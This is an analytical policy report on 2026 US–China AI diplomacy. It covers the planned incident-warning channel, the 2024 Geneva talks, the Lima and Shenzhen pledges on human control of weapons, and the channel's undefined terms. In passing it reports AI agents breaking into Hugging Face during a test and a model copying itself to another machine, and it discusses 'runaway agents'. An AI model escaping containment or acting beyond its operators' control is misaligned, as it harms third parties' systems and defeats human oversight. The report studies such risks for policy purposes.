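# A US–China Agreement on Advanced AI: Incident Warnings, Export Controls and the Prospects for a Treaty

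## What a US–China agreement on AI could be

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and in 2026 their governments resumed talks on AI's dangers. After a summit in Washington in September, both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). As of December 2026, they have no treaty or other binding agreement on AI. The talks concern advanced AI, also called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

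The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council, in otherwise similar wording, announced an "AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews printed both versions in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI and does not imply superhuman ability. In a November speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Draft treaties from outside government would go much further by limiting the training of advanced models.

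### Four forms of commitment

Governments can make firmer or looser commitments to each other. The main forms differ in who must approve them at home and what a government must do to withdraw.

| Form | Approval in the United States | Approval in China | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | The president or a department decides | The leadership or a ministry decides | Either side stops meeting |
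| Political commitment: a public promise without legal force | The president or a senior official makes it; the State Department reports significant written ones to Congress | Leaders or ministries make it, without ratification | Either side drops it, with no breach of law |
| Executive agreement: binding, but without the Senate's two-thirds vote | The president relies on presidential powers, an existing statute or a majority in both houses of Congress | Depending on the subject, a ministry, the State Council or the legislature's Standing Committee approves it | Either side gives notice under the agreement's terms; a US president can usually act alone |
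| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president ratifies | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification | Either side gives notice under the treaty's terms; in China the Standing Committee decides |

The distinction between an executive agreement and a treaty comes from US domestic law. Both are binding under international law, and China classifies its agreements by subject matter. A treaty is also much harder to get approved in Washington than in Beijing. China's Communist Party leadership settles such questions before the legislature votes. A US president needs 67 Senate votes if every senator is present, and no party has held that many seats on its own for decades.

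The September announcement is a political commitment. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, and the two governments then published separate statements. Governments can make and abandon such commitments quickly. An earlier official dialogue on AI, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of US administration, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. The Iran nuclear deal was also a political commitment, and President Trump took the United States out of it in 2018 with an announcement.

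A treaty would be harder to leave, but not as hard as the name suggests. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia without a Senate vote, by giving the six months' notice it required. Legal force also doesn't determine whether compliance can be checked. The Iran deal was not binding, yet it gave international inspectors unusually wide access. Drawing on earlier US–China mechanisms, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, attributes the durability of talks to other factors: regular meetings, a narrow scope and practical or strategic benefits for both sides.

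A political commitment or an executive agreement is probably enough for a warning channel. Limits on AI itself could require more, because US arms control law bars the president from agreeing to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model counts as an armament, but a president who signed a cap on training without Congress could expect a dispute over it.

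Whatever form an agreement takes, it would bind the two governments, but in the United States private companies build the models. A government that promises to report an accident in a company's laboratory can keep that promise only if the company tells it about the accident.

### Why rivals might warn each other

The strongest reason for a country to warn the other about an AI accident is self-protection. Suppose an AI system in one country malfunctions and breaks into computers in the other. The defenders can see that the intrusion starts on a rival's servers but not whether anyone ordered it, and they may have little time to find out. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government could easily read a technical failure as a deliberate hostile act and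 retaliate. A prompt message from the country where the accident began gives the other government another explanation before it decides how to respond. The sender benefits even if it cares nothing for the receiver's welfare, because it avoids retaliation for something it did not order.

This is why some analysts think a warning arrangement can work between governments that distrust each other. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, said the American proposal requires no strategic trust beforehand, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said in the same article that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. Chen was speaking of the wider dialogue, including talks on AI weapons, where his point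 is hard to dispute. Sun has the better case on accident warnings, at least for the sender, though the receiver still has to believe the message.

Another reason is that harm from AI can cross borders. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, can move through networks outside the country where its operators live. People's use of AI can also cause harm abroad. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy raises the worry that AI could give small groups or individuals biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. An outbreak that began in one country could reach the other within days, and an early warning would give the second country time to prepare.

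The other side may also be able to help. Xiao's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Xiao's account, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. But anyone can use such a model without asking Beijing, so the example supports having access to the other country's technology more than it supports a government channel.

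### Why they might stay silent

A useful warning contains information that the sender would rather keep secret. A government that tells a rival that a model escaped its test environment also reveals that the model was capable of escaping and that the safeguards failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as an argument for talking, but officials in Beijing can read it as a reason to say little. American officials have the same worry about what Beijing could learn from them.

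A government that sends a warning also risks blame, because it admits that the trouble started on its territory, and its rival may use the admission for commercial or political advantage. Events in 2026 gave both sides reason to expect that an honest report of a flaw could be used to justify a ban. Xiao recounts that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model, and that US officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

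A government that receives a warning of an AI accident may not believe it, because a government that wanted to disown a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. The sender can make the claim more credible by handing over technical records, such as logs of what the AI system did and when its operators lost control of it. But those records are the information the sender has most reason to protect. Officials can ease this problem by agreeing in advance which records would accompany a warning, but they cannot remove it.

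Sometimes a government would stay silent because it did not know enough to give a warning. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. Lim and Kok also note that the proposed arrangement gives companies no role. One of the experts they interviewed, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, regards the arrangement as a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily adopt. Such measures, which are often non-binding, make a rival's conduct easier to understand and so lower the risk of misjudgement. Harjani doubts, however, whether the two countries would use this one effectively.

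A government has most to gain from warning a rival about an AI incident when the rival will notice it anyway and may mistake it for an attack. It has least to gain when the failure stays inside a laboratory and nobody abroad can see it. These hidden failures may be the most instructive, since they could show a rival's engineers what is about to go wrong in their own systems, but self-interest alone will probably not lead governments to disclose them.

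### Three kinds of risk

The two governments use "AI risk" to cover dangers that need different remedies. In September, Bessent told CNBC that Washington wanted common ground on the main risks, including "runaway agents" and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business daily 信報.

Misuse by third parties is the danger that criminals, terrorists or other groups outside government use AI to do harm, for instance by attacking a power grid or making a pathogen. Both governments have an interest in preventing this, and Xiao expects the earliest progress here. Xiao's proposals include a list of infrastructure that both would treat as protected, voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and joint work against fraud and terrorist use. Some of these would not be easy to agree on, because they would restrain the governments' own hackers as well as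 private ones. An agreement on misuse also has to deal with access to capable models, because a group cannot misuse a model it cannot obtain.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way that they cannot promptly stop. This can happen without an enemy's involvement. The useful commitments concern how developers test models before release, what they report when a test goes wrong, and how quickly they report it. Xiao suggests a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare methods of evaluating models and classifying risk. Sharing safety tests carries a risk, however, because a good test of whether a model can break into computers also measures how well it does so, and a developer could use the test to improve that skill.

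Military escalation is the danger that AI makes a clash between the two states more likely or harder to stop, through a false warning, a misread cyber intrusion or a weapon that acts without a human decision. Here each government sees the other as the threat. The remedies resemble older arms control: crisis lines between commanders, rules that keep people in charge of certain weapons, and limits on what the armed forces deploy. ABC News reported that, alongside the AI channel, the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

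Xiao borrows a somewhat different division from the International AI Safety Report, in which the third category is systemic risks such as harm to children and lost jobs, and treats escalation as a possible result of a malfunction. The categories overlap. A runaway agent that damages a hospital network may look like a criminal attack to the hospital and like a military probe to the defence ministry. Whoever defines what triggers a warning therefore cannot assume that anyone will know the cause in the first hours.

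### How far apart the two countries are

What each government will sign depends partly on whether it thinks it is ahead in AI. Lim and Kok write that observers see China as slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge. Their examples of the most powerful models are Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The release of Kimi K3 strengthened the impression that the gap was narrow. Xiao recalls shock in Silicon Valley at how close Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had come to the best American ones. These are impressions, and neither account gives a figure for the gap.

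A comparison of released models also leaves out unreleased ones. If American companies withhold their strongest models, the gap between released models will shrink even if the real gap does not. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know little about them.

How many copies of its best model a country can run, and how much research it can do, depend on its computing power. The US lead over China is much larger in computing power than in model quality. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a United Nations scientific panel attributed about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and about 15% to China. The United States restricts chip exports to preserve that advantage.

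How China stays so close with a fifth of the computing power is disputed. Lim and Kok report that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Beijing called the charge groundless. If the agencies are right, China stays close partly because it has American models to learn from, so a short lag would not mean that it was about to take the lead.

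America's lead over China in AI makes limits harder to agree on than warnings about accidents, which would leave that lead roughly unchanged. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. A cap on training could preserve the American lead, which would suit Washington better than Beijing, or let China catch up, which Washington will not accept.

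The gap also limits how long restrictions in one country can hold back misuse. If Chinese open-weight models stay close behind the American frontier, a model with the hacking skills that an American company sells behind safeguards may soon be free to download. Once people have copied such a model, neither government can recall it.

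## The 2024 Geneva talks and the pledges on human control of weapons

The first official US–China talks on AI grew out of a November 2023 summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The two governments described the result differently. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists talks on AI among several areas for further dialogue and cooperation, but does not mention AI's risks. It also records Xi's complaint that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests".

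Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. The United States wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, while China wanted to discuss AI in general, including the technology that the United States was withholding. The two governments still disagreed about this after six months of preparation.

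### The Geneva meeting

The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China, according to the ministry's account as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

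Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

Each side used the meeting to complain about the other. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Watson did not specify what misuse she meant, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) pointed out. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) said the Chinese delegation protested against US "restrictions and repression" in AI. The delegation also wanted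 the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, while Watson spoke only of building "global consensus".

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that observers had expected none. The closest thing to common ground in the Chinese account was the observation that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

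On the eve of the talks, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons use. China had made no such promise before the Geneva talks and did not make one there.

### Why no second round followed

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes the break to the change of government in Washington, stating that the planned second round "was never placed on the agenda" after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. A commentator at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2024) had warned of this a week after the Geneva talks.

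This is a Chinese account of an American decision, and it covers only part of the gap. Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva without a second round. The election campaign probably made one harder to arrange, and so did the absence of a working group or joint task from Geneva. Without either, the dialogue could lapse without anyone having to cancel it.

A meeting between the leaders was not enough to restart the talks. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). No talks followed, and the two presidents did not agree to restart them until May 2026. By early September, officials had yet to hold a second round.

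Xiao considers the obstacles more political than technical and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, doubts that such talks are worth protecting. According to Fudan's summary, it regards US–China technology dialogues as mostly process with little substance. The Geneva talks fit that description, but they lasted only a day, so they are a poor test of what a regular dialogue could do.

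### The unofficial dialogues

Experts from both countries kept meeting in unofficial, or "track two", dialogues after their governments stopped. Participants in these dialogues do not represent their governments, so they can try out ideas without committing either country to them.

One of the oldest dialogues on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua University. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), it has been able to explore new issues before the governments had fully developed their positions. In a joint article in the magazine *Noema* in December 2020, for example, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who then headed Brookings, called for shared norms on military systems that use AI. The two governments made no joint statement on the subject for another four years. The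 article shows that senior people on both sides had already worked through the question, though it does not prove that the dialogue influenced the governments.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, mainly from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement of "red lines" for AI. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Two months later, the official delegations in Geneva could not produce a joint statement. The scientists had an easier task because they weren't defending export controls and couldn't enforce what they signed.

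These contacts are fragile too. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some have reason to worry that taking part will make later travel or academic exchange harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries as a safer option.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, six months after the Geneva talks. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a White House transcript.

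The agreement came at an unpromising time. China had suspended arms control talks in July over US weapons sales to Taiwan. At a September summit in Seoul on military AI, it declined to join about 60 countries in a non-binding pledge that covered nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*).

Each government published its own account of the Lima meeting. The wording below comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text, which appears in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*.

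| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision" to use them | The leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision" to use them |
| Military AI in general | The leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned |
| AI risk and safety | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety | Not mentioned |
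| International cooperation on AI | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | The leaders affirmed the need to enhance it |

The two texts' sentences on nuclear weapons match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The Chinese text has no counterpart to the White House's sentence on military AI, so Beijing can't be held to it.

In both English versions, the nuclear sentence is linked to AI by its place in a paragraph on the subject, but does not itself contain the words "artificial intelligence". The link is closer in the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, where the nuclear promise is the last clause of a sentence that begins with AI governance.

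The Lima promise is also narrower than the ones China had avoided, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Seoul text, governments agreed to keep human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of those weapons. The American promise of 2022 likewise covered the steps that inform a president's decision and those that carry it out. An AI system could wrongly report incoming missiles and leave a president ten minutes to respond without breaching the Lima promise.

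### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding than the one from 2024. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the interview at length.

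Bessent described the agreement in several ways that differ in scope. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. In the same sentence he added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved. The first version covers every military decision in which AI has a part, while the last covers only the start of major operations.

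The Chinese readout does not confirm any of them. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own remark and mentions neither weapons nor an agreement on AI. Xi had used nearly the same words in a July speech in Shanghai, which Xiao quotes, so the line can't be taken as a veiled reference to a new deal with Trump.

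Bessent may still be right about what the presidents said to each other. A Wall Street Journal report cited by Fudan's researchers listed autonomous weapons among three AI risks that the two sides were considering before their May summit. Beijing's silence is not a denial, since it also left the general sentence on military AI out of its Lima readout. But at Lima each government published the nuclear promise in its own name. The source for the Shenzhen understanding is an American minister's description in a television interview, and, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it would work.

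Bessent did not define "major", which could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the target or the risk of war. The definition matters a great deal. A single drone sinking a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait would be a small action but could have enormous consequences, and a cyberattack on a power grid may involve no weapons in the usual sense. Missile defences raise a different problem because they may have only seconds to react. The Phalanx guns on US warships can already track and fire at incoming missiles without a human command for each shot.

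"Involved" is equally vague. A commander might approve each strike, watch a screen with the power to call a strike off, or approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose several hundred targets by the evening. All three would satisfy Bessent's last version, which requires only that a human take part in the launch.

The strictest version would also conflict with American policy from before the summit. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. If Trump had promised a human in every military decision, the Pentagon would have had to rewrite its rules. The looser version would require little or no change, so it is the more likely reading.

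### What a pledge without verification achieves

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping these promises. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a person or a program would order a launch, because that depends on software and procedures in the most secret part of each country's armed forces. Even an inspector inside a command post would learn little. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation without thinking leaves much the same record as one who considers it carefully, and engineers could change the software after the inspection.

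Critics can fairly object that the Lima pledge ruled out something neither government meant to do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI, as Keaten (2024) reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The Biden administration had already committed itself to such control in a national security memorandum issued the month before Lima. Xi guards his authority closely and has little reason to hand a nuclear decision to a machine. The pledge was also not legally binding, and Biden had only two months left in office when he made it.

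Intentions can change, though. In the 1980s Soviet designers feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation, so they considered a fully automatic nuclear system before settling on one that kept a few officers in the launch chain. Faster missiles and shorter warning times could make automation tempting again, and US defence officials report that China is building the capacity to launch on warning of an attack. The pledges took almost no effort to make, but they create a modest obstacle, because a Chinese or American officer who proposed automatic launch today would have to explain why the country should break its leader's public promise.

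China had refused the Seoul text in September and resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. When it agreed in Lima in November, American officials learned that Xi was willing to make a narrow promise directly to the US president, which they could not have found out without asking.

The evidence is weaker for a third benefit, that a leaders' statement gives officials a mandate to go further. Fudan's researchers write that many observers took Lima as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend to wider strategic questions. But a mandate from one president is of little use if the next president's staff don't take it up, and in September 2026, nearly two years after Lima, Xiao wrote that the last official AI dialogue was still the one in Geneva.

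The Lima promise was easy to make and is easy to keep because neither country wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to make and keep because both armed forces want autonomous drones and faster targeting, and each fears that the other will get them first. A strict promise on those would restrain real programmes, so neither military is likely to accept it without some way to check on the other. A vague one would let each side decide that its own operations were not "major".

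Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they did reach an understanding in Shenzhen, both governments could publish the same sentence about it, as they did after Biden and Xi met in Lima.

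## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

Each government's summary of the September summit has about one sentence on the AI incident channel. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open or explained what kind of event would lead it to send a message.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) called for such a line less than three weeks after the Geneva talks, before the Trump administration took an interest in the idea. The governments took more than two years to agree on one. Economic officials negotiated it, rather than the diplomats and security officials who had met in Geneva.

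### From Beijing to New York

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the official contacts. On May 19 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and Trump and Bessent gave different impressions of it on television. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most capable models.

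Guo had announced a dialogue but mentioned no specific task for it, while Bessent had named one. Similarly, later in the year Chinese officials confirmed that there would be talks, and American officials described what the talks were for. In early September, Xiao criticised Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda or specific objectives, which Xiao wrote had left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

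Relations worsened over the summer. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards. Bessent was also the American official negotiating over AI accidents, some of which would occur at those companies.

Some of the groundwork was unofficial. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Steven Kelly and Mark Beall, describes the "quiet preparatory work" they did in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit, testing frameworks and looking for common ground on loss of control. Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. Beall once directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre.

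The incident channel first came up publicly on September 20, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, four days before the presidents' talks in Washington. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. He compared AI to other cross-border activities and said the two leading AI powers needed to become less opaque to each other. According to Lim and Kok, he also said that the dialogue was now in place and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. He did not explain how the notifications would work.

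Xinhua's report of the same meeting, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade. It mentions AI only at the end, in one sentence noting that the two teams also discussed "AI-related issues". Since Beijing confirmed the channel within a week, it is more likely that officials did not want to commit themselves before Xi had spoken to Trump than that Beijing disliked the American proposal.

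### What the governments announced in Washington

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last night of Xi's visit. According to its main sentence on AI, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries had set up the SI Dialogue to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next exchange due by November 2026. The two countries had also agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents.

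China released a list of eight agreed outcomes. The English version, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), closely matches the American text. It includes a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents that "will also be set up". The future tense shows that the channel did not yet exist.

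The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese release does not confirm this. The name has no practical effect, but the difference between the two accounts shows why it is worth checking the Chinese text when Washington reports an agreement with Beijing.

Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange or round, which suggests they were counting an earlier one, probably the New York meeting. If so, the first official session on AI since Geneva was part of a weekend of trade talks, and neither side has published a list of AI specialists who attended.

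The wording also became weaker between New York and Washington. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism, which suggests that each government would warn the other when a certain kind of event occurred. The published agreement is for a communication channel, and neither text contains a promise to use it to notify the other side. Nobody has explained the change. It may only reflect a drafter's preference, or it may be the most that Beijing would accept.

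Soon afterwards, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote a post, quoted by Stan, that supported dialogue with other countries but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The channel connects only two governments, so his warning applied more to what might follow it than to the channel itself.

### The November deadline

Bessent gave his fullest description of the arrangement on November 10, six weeks after the Washington summit, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed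 to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but he did not describe it as already in use.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's English readout includes Xi's general appeal for coordination on AI safety but nothing on the channel, the dialogue or model testing. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could in principle include AI.

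In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump names "super intelligence" alongside farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. This is the American term in Chinese translation, and the report uses it only for Trump's remarks, with "artificial intelligence" used for Xi's. It also records Xi saying that communication between the two countries' teams has to keep pace with the leaders' diplomacy, and lists He Lifeng among those present. Both officials who had discussed the channel in New York were therefore in Shenzhen, but the report does not mention a separate meeting on AI.

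On the American side, Bessent also did not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue in his interview the next day, as AsiaOne reported it, though he presented the understanding on military AI as a major achievement of the trip. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua's readouts nor the report of Bessent's interview supports this, so relying on it would be unwise.

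Whether the SI Dialogue met its November deadline therefore depends on what counts as an exchange. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had described that summit beforehand as a step in the dialogue, so both governments could claim they had kept to the schedule. There is no public sign of a working session with named delegations, like the one in Geneva. Officials may have held one privately or postponed it.

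The channel is probably not operating yet. Bessent did not announce on November 20 that it had opened, though that would have been an easy success to report. This is weak evidence, because two offices can exchange telephone numbers without announcing it. But if the line is open and unannounced, many officials in both governments won't know about it when they need it.

### The known terms and the missing ones

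A working warning arrangement depends on practical details, such as who answers the telephone. The table lists what the two governments have made public.

| Part | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "SI incident" in the American text, an AI-related incident in the Chinese one | A definition, a threshold or examples |
| Sender and receiver | The two governments | Which offices, and whether companies have a role |
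| Content | Only the general purpose of alerting the other side | Which facts a message must contain |
| Deadline | None | Whether one exists, and what would start the clock |
| Duty to reply | None | Whether the receiver must answer, or may ask questions first |
| Confidentiality | None | Who may see a message and what they may do with it |
| Follow-up | A dialogue on AI exists alongside the channel | Whether it will review incidents |

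The morning after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be grave enough to use the channel and what the governments would tell each other. Officials could have settled some of these points in private, and there are good reasons to keep a contact list secret. There is less reason to hide the definition of an incident, because companies would need to know it to report one.

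#### What would count as an incident

American officials have described the trigger in three ways. In New York they called it an incident that could affect national security, in the fact sheet any SI incident, and in the November speech a serious incident. These descriptions cover different events. Suppose a model in a Chinese laboratory copies itself to another machine in the same building, and engineers delete the copy an hour later. That is an AI incident, and many researchers would call it serious, but it has not affected American national security. Now suppose a gang uses a freely downloadable model to shut down a port. National security is plainly at stake, but the model did what its users asked, and the government of the country where it was trained may know nothing about the attack.

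Xiao lists events that communication arrangements might cover: major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures that affect critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The list is a reasonable start, but it is too broad to determine when a government should send a report. Frontier models behave unexpectedly so often that if officials reported every case, the recipients would soon stop reading the reports. Vulnerabilities pose a different problem because attackers may not have used them yet. A government that reported one before engineers had fixed it would give its rival a way to attack the system.

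A narrow trigger has the opposite problem. If governments must send a warning only when an incident affects the other country's national security, the sender has to judge that effect, and a government that prefers silence can always conclude that the incident falls below the threshold. Sun Chenghao, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, suggests a protocol for classifying incidents. This would help because the two governments could send a short message at once about any incident that had reached computers in the other country, and leave contained laboratory failures for a regular meeting.

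Before the two countries met in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use the talks to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. The public record of the talks contains no such definition.

#### Who would send the message, and what it would contain

Neither government has named an office to run the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it, but Bessent's Treasury Department does not defend US networks, and He, a vice premier responsible for the economy, does not run an emergency desk. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later become more formal.

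The choice of agency affects what a message can achieve. A technical team, such as a national computer emergency centre, can quickly provide the addresses an attack is coming from and advise the other side on what to block. A senior political office can credibly promise that nobody in its government ordered the attack, which a technical team can't, but it would have to ask the technicians for the facts. Each side probably needs both kinds of contact, with staff who can work in both languages at any hour.

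A useful first message could be short. The sender would say when the incident began, which of the receiver's systems it may have reached, whether it is still going on, and that the sender's government did not order it. None of this requires the sender to describe the model's design or abilities. The receiver would later want more information, especially the logs, but that exchange can be slower and harder without making the first message less useful.

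#### How fast, and whether anyone must answer

No reporting deadline is public. A deadline that ran from when a company notices a failure could pass before the government had heard about it. Starting it when the government finds out would avoid that problem, but a company could then stay quiet for two weeks without causing a breach. That rule would achieve little unless companies were also required to report failures to their own government.

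The two governments have not said whether the receiver of a warning must reply. Without an acknowledgement, the sender does not know whether the right person has read the warning. A right to ask questions would matter even more, because in many incidents the harmed country will notice before the government of the country where the AI system runs. The most useful message may then be a question from the harmed country about whether the system is the other side's and whether the other side can stop it. Bessent's description, in which each side alerts the other, does not cover such questions, though the broader phrase "communication channel" could.

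#### What happens to a warning afterwards

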